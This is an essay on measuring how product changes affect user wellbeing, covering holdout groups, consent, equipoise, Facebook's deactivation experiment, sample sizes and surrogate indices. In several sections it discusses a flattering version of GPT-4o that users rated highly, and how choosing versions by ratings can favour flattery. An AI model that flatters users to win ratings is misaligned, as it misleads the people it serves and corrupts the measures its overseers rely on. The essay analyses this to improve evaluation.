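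Ads can drive people away. The music service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of ads for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). By the end, the group with the most ads had 2 percent fewer weekly listeners than the group with the usual number. If Facebook's ads had driven away the 2 percent of users who valued it least, the median valuation among those who stayed would be roughly $1.40 too high, which is more than the difference the survey found.

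Brynjolfsson and colleagues have evidence that ads did not drive people away on a large scale. If they had, the group with ads should contain fewer long-standing members, but its median member had been on Facebook 11 days longer than the holdout group's, out of more than 11 years. The researchers also added imaginary long-standing members to the holdout group to make the medians equal. The result remained insignificant whether they gave these people the lowest valuations or the highest. This is fairly reassuring, though it relies on how long the remaining users had been members, which is less direct than counting how many people had left each group.

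The study also lost people who didn't respond. Meta sent invitations to 9.6 million users, of whom 1.2 million saw one and about 53,000 answered the main question. The response rate was 3.1 percent in the holdout group and 2.4 percent among people with ads. The researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who were less likely to respond, based on characteristics such as age, number of friends and recent activity. Weighting can't correct for differences that Facebook doesn't record, which may include unhappiness.

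A company can avoid much of this bias by surveying everyone it assigned to each group, including people who have since quit. It would have to reach them by email or through an outside body, and many would not reply.

### Friends on the other side

The holdout group is also not fully separate from users who see ads. With 0.5 percent of users in the group, a member with 200 friends has, on average, one friend who is also in it, while the other 199 see ads. If ads make those friends post less, the member sees fewer posts too.

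Statisticians call this interference. Suppose ads cost each user $1 a month in annoyance and another $3 because their friends use Facebook less. People with ads lose $4 and people in the holdout group lose $3, so the experiment finds a cost of $1. Interference can also hide benefits, for instance if advertising helps pay for posts and videos that both groups enjoy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say their result describes one person losing ads while everyone else keeps them.

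A company could instead withhold a change from whole cities, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. But there are far fewer cities than users, which makes the comparison much less precise. Interference may be weaker for a chatbot that people use alone, but it would not disappear. If people confide in a chatbot instead of calling their friends, some of the friends who get fewer calls will be in the holdout group.

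### When the answer changes with time

A long holdout can catch effects that take months to appear. Facebook found one when it tried sending some users only its more relevant notifications. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment ran for more than a year. Time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year people who received fewer notifications were spending more time there than the comparison group. The title of Meta's 2022 report credits the change with "increasing both user satisfaction and app usage". Sigerson and colleagues do not give the size of either effect. Most industry experiments last two weeks or less, and a company that judged this one by early use would have kept the extra notifications.

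The reverse can happen too. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, and most other measures of activity were also up. After two years they were less active than other users.

Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, who mostly agreed that early and late effects point in the same direction. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of them. But two months may not be long enough. In the Pandora experiment, the effect of ads kept growing for over a year and ended up about three times as large as it was after a month. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so little is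 known about how those effects develop.

The workshop participants thought reversals were more likely when a company changes the quality of what it shows people. Flattery could well belong in that category, because people enjoy it immediately and may discover only later that it misled them.

### Holdouts and flattery

OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, was in effect a very short holdout experiment, since some users received HH and others did not. Keeping the two groups separate for a year would have let OpenAI distinguish the effect of HH from seasonal changes, which it could not do by tracking held-out users alone. A year would also have given people time to regret bad advice or to quit.

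But if people kept enjoying the flattery after a year, HH would still have had the better ratings. The difference between the groups would have been T + B, the real gain plus the shared bias, so OpenAI would still have needed a better question.

Facebook has asked a holdout group about wellbeing directly. In 2018 it began ranking posts by how likely they were to lead to "meaningful social interactions", and it withheld the change from some users for six months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites internal documents on the results. In a holdout test that year, the new ranking increased the number of people who gave Facebook the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users and the six-month holdout group. If Facebook split the sample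 evenly, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Any average effect on the wellbeing of people who stayed on Facebook was therefore probably tiny, unless it reached both groups through their friends.

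## Consent and fairness when a control group goes without

The people in Facebook's holdout groups never agreed to join them. The 689,003 users in an experiment on emotions that Facebook ran in January 2012 hadn't agreed to take part either, and the experiment caused an outcry when the results were published in 2014.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether people catch moods from their friends' posts. For one week, Facebook hid some posts with positive words in one group's newsfeeds and some posts with negative words in another's. Each time the newsfeed loaded, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the viewer's user ID. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

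Software then counted the emotional words in these users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, a fall of 0.02 SD, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction. (The paper gives one of the four effects as 0.001 SD, but its test statistic implies about 0.01.) Word counts are a rough guide to mood, since people may write less cheerfully to fit in with a gloomier feed. The average harm was probably tiny, though it may have been much greater for a few people.

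The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone agrees to when opening an account, as informed consent. The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma wrote that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent with" informed consent and the chance to opt out. The Common Rule, which governs human research in the United States, treats both as best practice in most cases, but it did not bind Facebook because Facebook is a private company. Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, decided that the experiment fell outside its review program because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

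So a company in Facebook's position largely decides for itself whether to ask users for consent. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), the proposed DETOUR Act would have changed this in the United States by requiring notice and consent for behavioral experiments on users, including A/B tests.

### The case for asking

A holdout uses some people to produce knowledge for the company and for other users, and those people may have a worse few months as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* calls this a relative net risk, meaning that what a participant gets may be acceptable in itself but is worse than an available alternative. People differ in how much of that risk they would take on for strangers, and the only way to find out is to ask them. Having users accept terms of service isn't a substitute, because someone who accepted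 them years ago can't have known which feature the company would later withhold.

Fairness is a separate problem that consent doesn't fully solve. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses experiments that give money to some poor households and not to others that are just as poor. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some of those left out saw the division as unfair. Resentment can lower their wellbeing, which is bad in itself and also makes the change being tested look better than it is, because it is compared against their lowered scores. A company can avoid this resentment by keeping the control group secret, but then the people in it can't object.

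### Not knowing which is better

Doctors face the same problem when they assign patients to treatments at random. The usual answer is that they may do so only in equipoise, a state of real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that this rule would forbid almost every trial if it required doctors to find both treatments equally promising. Whoever designs a trial usually has a hunch, and the first few results will favor one treatment anyway. He proposed "clinical equipoise" instead, which exists when experts disagree, or soon will, about which treatment is better. A doctor with a firm preference may still run the trial if responsible colleagues prefer the other treatment, but the trial must be good enough that its result could settle the disagreement.

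This gives a company a fairly strong argument for a wellbeing holdout. If a team's only evidence that its change helps people is a rise in ratings, it has little more than a hunch, and nobody yet knows that the holdout group is missing anything. Freedman's other condition rules out a holdout too small to detect a plausible effect, because people would then go without the change for nothing.

The rule applies to suspected harm too. Before OpenAI launched HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, experts might honestly have disagreed about whether it was good for users. Once they agree that a version misleads people, a company can't keep a group on it for a year to find out how badly. Facebook's no-ads group is easier to justify because it spares some people a possible harm and changes nothing for everyone else.

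Equipoise works less well outside medicine. Independent experts rarely study product changes, and a company that picks its own experts can probably find some who disagree. Equipoise also does not replace consent, and Freedman accepted that difficulties about consent remain.

### Objecting to the test but not the policy

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that many people object when a company changes its product for half of its users and checks what happens. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, mostly Americans recruited online. The objection seems odd if it is acceptable for companies to change their products for everyone without asking, as they do all the time.

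In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. In one version, the director prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, and in another, the director puts up posters. In the other versions, the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. Each participant read one version and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badges and 4.35 for the posters, but 2.74 for the experiment.

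The gap was smaller in six of seven other scenarios, including retirement plans and genetic testing, averaging 0.44 SD. Healthcare workers disliked the experiments as much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers classified people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had given consent or notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about an imposed policy made that complaint, though neither story mentioned asking anyone.

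Meyer told Nautilus in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever runs a company or a hospital. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that organizations that can run randomized experiments often have an ethical obligation to do so.

Still, Meyer and colleagues' argument shows only that testing an option and imposing it deserve the same treatment. Someone could accept that and demand consent for both, which they agree is often reasonable. The argument also assumes that neither option is objectionable or clearly better, which is in doubt when a company suspects harm.

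The finding is disputed. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, compare it to serving guests a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30 percent can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to choosing at random, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The fair comparison is between the experiment and the policy each person likes least. Participants had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this by pairing ratings from different people. In seven scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They also thought the hospital scenario was flawed because only in the experiment does the director knowingly withhold a lifesaving measure from some patients.

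Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, 2020). In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked least, and 24 percent objected to the experiment but to neither policy. That largely answers the statistical criticism. However, 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best of the three.

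It is less clear how far experiment aversion extends. In 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues ran seven studies in medical settings and concluded that the aversion does not generalize (summarized in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). But it did appear in the one that repeated the original study. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the other six changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

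People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how to run a program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent called an experiment the most moral option. When another group knew their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment, as did 67 percent of a small group of policy experts. Participants were choosing for other people, and the chance to earn money from what the experiment taught them may have raised these figures.

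This doesn't settle whether a holdout is right, but it suggests companies should look at what each group receives before attributing objections to a public dislike of science. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to the emotion experiment because of what Facebook did to the feed. That seems plausible, since many users would also have minded if Facebook had hidden cheerful posts from everybody.

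### How consent weakens the signal

Some researchers don't ask participants for consent because asking would bias the measurement. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on 1 percent of users of the platform TipTop. These users had accepted such tests in the terms and conditions but did not know about this one. They were not asked because volunteers might have differed from other users, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) gives the same reasons for not asking people in a study of abuse on a social network.

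A study can miss much of a harm when the people most vulnerable to it are less likely to consent. Suppose a change lowers the wellbeing of a vulnerable 10 percent of users by 0.50 SD and does nothing to the rest, so the average harm is 0.05 SD. If vulnerable people agree to take part half as often as others, they make up only 5.3 percent of the study, and the average harm in it is 0.026 SD. Because the number of answers needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, detecting the harm would take about 22,700 answers per group instead of 6,300, and the study would still understate it by almost half. Assigning volunteers to groups at random makes the comparison fair among volunteers, but it doesn't correct for the absence of people who declined.

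A company could reduce the damage by making consent easy to give. The NIH Collaboratory, an American program for medical trials in everyday care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking if they would help find out. A company could ask all new users the same question and draw its holdouts at random from those who say yes. Where advance notice would ruin a study, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining the study to participants afterwards, which is honest but too late for anyone who would have refused.

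### Making people wait instead

In a waitlist trial, the control group gets the product when the study ends. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a wellbeing app called Flourish this way with 486 students at three American colleges. One group, chosen at random, got the app and was asked to use it at least twice a week, while the other had only the usual college support. Both groups answered surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

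By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waitlist group, by 0.33 SD. Their loneliness and sense of belonging also improved more. The groups did not differ significantly in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The evidence that the benefit grew over time is fairly weak, because none of the trends would stay significant after a strict correction for testing eleven measures. Two authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

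Waitlists also make wellbeing surveys harder to interpret. Students with the app knew they had it and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from these expectations or from feeling supported, rather than from the app's content. Giving a second group a different app would have helped to separate these causes. Waitlists also limit long-term measurement, because once the waitlist group gets the product, no comparison group remains to show its effect over a year.

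A staggered rollout applies the waitlist design to a whole user base. For example, a company might launch a change to a randomly chosen tenth of users each week and compare those who have it with those still waiting. Nobody waits longer than nine weeks, but the comparison will miss effects that take a year to appear, like that of Facebook's notifications. It can also be hard to persuade an organization to accept the delay. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to launch programs with uncertain effects on a large scale than to introduce them gradually.

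Opt-in panels avoid secrecy by recruiting people who agree to have their product altered, sometimes without the company's help. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, which changed participants' feelings towards political opponents within days. But people willing to install such an extension are unusual, so panels lose some of the signal for the reasons above.

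### A stopping rule

Any of these designs can leave people on the worse option for longer than necessary. A stopping rule limits this by specifying in advance what evidence will end the trial. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false positives. With four checks at the usual 5 percent level, a change with no effect would appear to have one about 13 percent of the time.

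The O'Brien–Fleming rule, common in medical trials, keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5 percent by requiring very strong evidence at the early checks. For example, a company might plan to collect 6,300 answers per group and check the results after each quarter, with new respondents each time.

| Check | Answers per group so far | Stop if the groups differ by more than |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,575 | 0.144 SD |
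| Second | 3,150 | 0.072 SD |
| Third | 4,725 | 0.048 SD |
| Fourth | 6,300 | 0.036 SD |

If the change really raises or lowers wellbeing by 0.10 SD, the trial has about an 87 percent chance of ending by the second check. With the extra checks, a trial needs only about 2 percent more answers to keep the same statistical power.

Stopping early exaggerates the measured effect. A trial that ends at the first check will report a difference of at least 0.144 SD, even if the true difference is 0.10 SD. This is selection noise again, and a reason to survey people again after the trial ends. A company might also set a lower threshold for harm than for benefit and accept more false alarms. Freedman would stop a trial when no open-minded expert could still favor the losing option, which may happen before the results reach any threshold.

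### How many people need to go without

For a product with 100 million users, a holdout of 0.5 percent is 500,000 people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80 percent power takes about 6,300 answers per group. If 2 percent of the holdout group respond, the company gets 10,000 answers, more than it needs. The other 490,000 people go without the change but provide no answers.

The holdout could be much smaller if more people answered the survey. It could also be half the size if the company surveyed a very large number of users who have the change, because the extra answers would make the comparison more precise without withholding the change from anyone else.

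| Response rate | Holdout needed, equal groups | Holdout needed, very large comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 315,000 | 157,000 |
| 10% | 63,000 | 31,400 |
| 50% | 12,600 | 6,300 |

Shrinking the holdout from 500,000 people to the last figure would spare nearly 494,000 people. Reaching a 50 percent response rate would probably take payment and several reminders, but paying 3,150 people in the holdout $20 each would cost only $63,000. A higher rate should also make the answers more representative. Companies that keep large holdouts and send out cheap surveys save money by making more people go without.

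Sometimes people outside the holdout also lose part of a feature. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes a design in which a feature that connects two users is switched off whenever either of them is in the holdout. With a 10 percent holdout, someone outside it with 200 friends would lose the feature with 20 of them, on average.

### A safety feature for teenagers

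Suppose a chatbot company builds a feature that recognizes when a teenager may be in danger of self-harm, stops the conversation from making things worse and points to a crisis line. Suppose also that one teenage user in 10,000 would otherwise come to serious harm in a year, and that the feature halves this risk. A trial would need about 470,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. By the end, about 47 teenagers in the group without the feature would have come to serious harm, roughly two dozen more than in the other group. A wellbeing survey would not detect a difference that affects so few people.

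If experts already agree that the protection is needed, there is no equipoise and the company should give it to everyone. The company can still learn from incident reports and from tests of how the model responds.

A holdout is easier to defend when a feature's effects are in doubt, as with an alert to parents when a teenager seems distressed. An alert might bring help sooner, or it might teach teenagers to stop confiding in anyone. The company could keep basic protections for everyone, introduce the alerts in random order over a few weeks, and let an outside committee stop the trial based on either survey results or incidents. It should ask parents for permission and teenagers for their agreement. But the teenagers most at risk from an alert may be those with hostile or absent parents, few of whom are likely to return the permission form.

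## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiment: sample size and speed

A company that asks for consent can also pay people to give up its whole product for a while. Researchers at Meta and several universities did this with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 American presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The experiment is the largest so far on how leaving social media affects people's feelings, and its results show how many participants are needed to detect a small change in wellbeing.

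### Paying people to leave

From August 31 to September 12, Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds. Those who clicked said how much money they would want to deactivate their account for one week or six. Anyone who would accept $25 a week could join, and the survey organization NORC questioned them before and after.

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the invitation | 10,597,957 | 2,633,479 |
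| Clicked on it | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Would leave for $25 a week | 76,980 | 71,769 |
| Gave consent | 52,821 | 51,955 |
| Completed the first survey | 25,484 | 23,494 |
| Entered the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |

The main analysis left out people who used the platform for 15 minutes a day or less, as the researchers had planned. The final survey was completed by 0.17 percent of the people who saw the Facebook invitation and 0.51 percent of those who saw the Instagram one. Participants were more liberal and more politically engaged than other users, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for the differences they could observe.

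The researchers randomly assigned 27 percent of participants to stay away for six weeks, from September 23 until just after the election, for $150. The other 73 percent, the control group, received $25 to stay away for the first week only. Having the control group leave for a week shortened the difference between the groups to five weeks, but it meant that everyone had signed up to leave, gone through deactivation and been paid for it. If only one group had done so, its members might have guessed that they were supposed to feel better, or the other group might have lost interest and skipped the final survey. The groups still earned different amounts, and the extra $125 may have cheered some people up a little.

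The final survey asked how much of the time in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed and anxious, with five answers from "never" to "all of the time". The control group's week away fell before that four-week period. The six-week group could use their accounts again from November 4, when the survey opened, so late respondents' answers partly covered time back on the platform. Nearly 80 percent of people answered before November 7, which limits this problem.

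On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the six-week group used the platform anyway, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. To estimate the effect of leaving completely, the researchers divided the difference between the groups by the difference in use, which was 0.871 for Facebook and 0.893 for Instagram.

### A small improvement

The researchers combined the three answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved it by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD.

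| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.031 to 0.089 | 0.008 to 0.074 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| q-value, corrected for 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Happiness alone | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Depression alone (improvement) | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety alone (improvement) | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |

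The experiment was mainly about politics, and the researchers tested 61 outcomes. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. A q-value accounts for this by estimating what share of results at least as strong as a given one would be false positives. The Facebook result remains clearly significant after this correction, but the Instagram result does not meet the researchers' preset 0.05 threshold. Someone interested only in wellbeing from the start could reasonably use the uncorrected p-value. Even without the correction, the Instagram experiment, with 13,480 final answers, had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.041 SD.

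The effects may have differed between groups. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, and people over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger people did. The researchers hadn't planned to compare these groups, so the differences need confirmation.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that leaving Facebook would move a person from the middle of the wellbeing distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The average effect across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22 percent of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15 percent. Seven earlier experiments on quitting social media found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, but all were much smaller,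 and small studies may get more attention when they happen to find large effects.

The experiment compared using Facebook with whatever people did instead, which was mostly using other apps. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes a day on their phones overall. The experiment can't show what would happen if everybody left at once or if people stayed away for years. Participants also knew they had left, which may have influenced their answers.

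### How many answers a small effect takes

With two equal groups, the number of final answers needed is:

Answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in SD, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect).

| True effect | Answers per group | Invitations, both groups |
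|---|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | 4,361 | 5.2 million |
| 0.02 SD | 39,250 | 47 million |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 187 million |

The last column assumes that 0.17 percent of invitations lead to a final answer, as they did for Facebook. That rate is too low for an ordinary product test, which would not need people willing to leave. If everyone who clicked had continued at the same rate as those who would leave for $25, detecting 0.01 SD would have taken about 21 million invitations instead of 187 million. It would still have taken 314,000 final answers, which would cost nearly $8 million at the $25 minimum the researchers paid each person for completing both surveys.

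Effects of 0.01 SD matter because one change to a product should usually do less than removing the product. But if Facebook both helps and harms people, a change that removed only the worst harm could do more good than leaving, which also gives up the benefits. Still, most changes that companies test are small adjustments, and it would be surprising if many of them had a tenth of the effect of therapy.

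The experiment needs more answers when some people don't comply. The difference in Facebook use between the groups was 0.871 of what it would have been with perfect compliance, so an effect of 0.060 SD appears as a difference of only 0.052 SD. Detecting that takes about 5,750 answers per group instead of 4,361. A company avoids this problem when it can switch a feature off for users directly.

### Getting more from each answer

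The most useful way to reduce the number of answers a study needs is to ask people the same questions before the experiment starts. Much of the variation in the final answers comes from some people being generally happier than others, which the first survey already records. If r is the correlation between the final answers and the first survey's predictions of them, adjusting for those predictions multiplies the variance, and so the number of answers needed, by 1 − r². A study needs 9 percent fewer answers when r is 0.3 and 64 percent fewer when r is 0.8.

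Based on the standard errors and group sizes in the online appendix of Allcott and colleagues, the standard error for Facebook would have been about 0.019 SD without adjustment, instead of 0.015 SD. Adjustment therefore reduced the variance by about 40 percent, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.63. The reduction for Instagram was similar. The true reductions were probably larger, because this calculation ignores the survey weights, which usually increase the error. With a 40 percent reduction, detecting 0.01 SD would take 94,000 answers per group instead of 157,000.

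The first survey also let the study correct for a chance difference between the groups. The people assigned to leave Facebook for six weeks had been 0.05 SD worse off than the control group before anyone left, a difference nearly as large as the effect of leaving. Comparing only the final answers might have hidden about half of the improvement. Facebook's no-ads holdout group can't be corrected this way, because the company assigns people to it when they join, before they have any experience of Facebook to ask about.

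Unequal groups reduce precision. If a share p of participants is in one group, the total number of answers needed for the same precision rises by a factor of 1 / (4p(1 − p)) compared with an even split. A 27–73 split requires 27 percent more answers, and a 10–90 split requires 2.8 times as many. The researchers accepted this because deactivation payments were six times as high for a person in the six-week group as for a person in the control group. If everyone had collected the full payment, the 27–73 split would have cost about 15 percent less in deactivation payments than an even split with the same precision. Including $25 per person for the surveys reduces the saving to about 6 percent.

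A company can also use one survey for many tests. If it assigns people to each test independently, it can use the same 314,000 answers to check separately whether changes to the search page and to notifications help. Running more tests produces more false positives, so a company that launches the apparent winners is again selecting partly on noise.

### Twenty-six decisions or eight

A two-week A/B test allows a team to make up to 26 decisions a year, each building on the last. An outcome measured after six weeks allows eight, and one measured after six months allows two. Surveys also take time to organize, and the deactivation experiment took about eleven weeks from the first invitation to the last answer, which would allow four decisions a year. The analysis took far longer, and Allcott and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in November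 2026, six years after the election.

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They can run many at the same time, so they can still test lots of ideas when an outcome is slow, but they have to wait longer to use what they learn.

Speed can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a team repeatedly picks the better-scoring of two versions. On average, the wellbeing gained with each pick is proportional to the correlation between the versions' scores and their real effects on wellbeing. A perfect six-week measure allows eight picks a year. A two-week measure allows 26, so it needs a correlation of only 8/26, or 0.31, to do as well, and only 0.08 to match a perfect six-month measure. And no survey is perfect. If versions typically differ by 0.01 SD in their real effects, a survey with 4,361 answers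 per group has a correlation of only about 0.42 with those effects, because the differences it measures are mostly noise.

So a company has good reason to use quick measures, as long as they correlate positively with wellbeing and continue to do so. If users reward flattery that harms them, the correlation may be negative, in which case a team that makes 26 picks a year will do damage more than three times as fast as one that makes eight.

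### Predicting the slow outcome

A surrogate is a quick measure that stands in for a slow outcome. Doctors have long used them, for instance when they judge a cancer drug by the size of a tumor instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to combine several surrogates into one prediction:

1. Take past data that contain both the quick measures and the slow outcome, such as satisfaction after two weeks and wellbeing after six months.
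2. Fit a model that predicts the slow outcome from the quick measures. Its prediction for each person is the surrogate index.
3. Run a short experiment and record only the quick measures.
4. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' averages is the estimated effect on the slow outcome.

For example, suppose people in the past data who were 1 SD more satisfied after two weeks had wellbeing 0.3 SD higher after six months. A change that raises satisfaction by 0.10 SD would then be predicted to raise six-month wellbeing by 0.03 SD.

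The researchers tried the method on a job-training program in California, using the first six quarters of employment records to predict the program's effect on employment over nine years. The prediction was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35 percent smaller. It was more precise because the index leaves out changes in people's later careers that are unrelated to their early employment.

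The method relies on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that among people with the same quick measures and background, those who got the change have the same long-term prospects as those who didn't. In the example, 0.10 SD of extra satisfaction must predict the same extra wellbeing whether it comes from good advice, a lucky week or the new version of the product. The second, comparability, is that the relationship in the past data also holds for the people in the experiment.

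Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain in the final version of the paper that surrogacy can't be tested with the data normally available for this method. A test would require data on both who received the change and how people were doing in the long run, and a company with that data wouldn't need a surrogate.

Surrogacy can fail even when a change affects the slow outcome only through the quick one. Cheerful people may rate a chatbot highly and also be doing well six months later. If so, raising someone's rating won't make them as well off as a cheerful person. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this confounding can make surrogate estimates too large or even give them the wrong sign, as when a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention.

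The deactivation experiment shows how misleading such patterns can be. When its researchers ignored the random assignment and compared heavy Instagram users with otherwise similar light users, the heavy users seemed slightly better off, but the randomized comparison suggested that using Instagram made people worse off.

### Why optimizing a surrogate breaks it

Even a surrogate that satisfied the assumption in every past experiment can fail once a company starts to optimize it. Sigerson and colleagues recount an example from a workshop participant. A company might notice that, in past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. It could then raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Because such notifications played no part in the past experiments, there would be little reason to expect the same rise on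 day 60.

Flattery would do the same to a rating. Suppose that most differences in past ratings reflected how helpful the answers were, and that the surrogate index correctly predicted a 0.03 SD gain in later wellbeing from a 0.10 SD gain in those ratings. If a new version raised ratings by 0.10 SD through flattery, the index would still predict a 0.03 SD gain in wellbeing, even if the true effect was zero.

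Choosing versions by their ratings makes this more likely. If versions vary equally in helpfulness and flattery, on average half of the winner's ratings advantage will come from flattery. If flattery is easier to increase, so that its variance between versions is three times as large, its share will be three quarters.

A product change also usually stays in place after the test. The quick measures record people's responses in the first two weeks, but the product keeps affecting them for the rest of the six months. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this violates the classical surrogacy assumption even without any gaming. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* reports a method for such lasting changes that had 59.8 percent less bias than simpler forecasts, averaged over two real experiments.

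### How accurate surrogates have been

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test, a Netflix review of early and late decisions. The surrogate used 14 days of data to predict the 63-day results for 1,098 versions. Early and late decisions agreed 95 percent of the time, but this overstates the surrogate's performance. Because 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, a rule of never launching anything would also have matched most of the time. Of the versions the surrogate would have launched, 79 percent were winners by the 63-day measure. It found 65 percent of all the winners and never chose a version that was significantly harmful.

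Zhang and colleagues argue that running more tests makes up for the winners that shorter tests miss. A company would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month tests, and it could run up to four times as many. That seems right for Netflix. But the surrogate was an early reading of the same measure it was predicting, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether one kind of measure, such as a rating, can predict another, such as wellbeing.

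Netflix has also tested proxies that differ from the outcome. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to compare a new proxy with its old one, then adopted the new one and calculated it for 257 tests. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied 15 tests in which clicks were the proxy and plays were the outcome the company cared about. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. Chou recommends deciding by a weighted average of the two effects, with more weight on plays as tests get larger. The best weight on plays was 48 percent with 5 million people per group and about 90 percent with 25 million.

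Relying on the proxy alone gets riskier as tests grow, because a larger test detects smaller changes in clicks, including those that do nothing for plays. Under the settings of Chou's simulation, with a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, a change that did nothing for the outcome would pass a proxy-only test about 28 percent of the time with 1,000 people per group and about 45 percent with 20,000. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can easily run tests this large.

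Blending would be harder with wellbeing. To choose the weights, a company must know how effects on ratings and effects on wellbeing correlated in past tests, and few companies have measured both. With only a few thousand survey answers, the formula would also put most of the weight on ratings if they had seemed to track wellbeing before, so a model that had become more flattering would pass.

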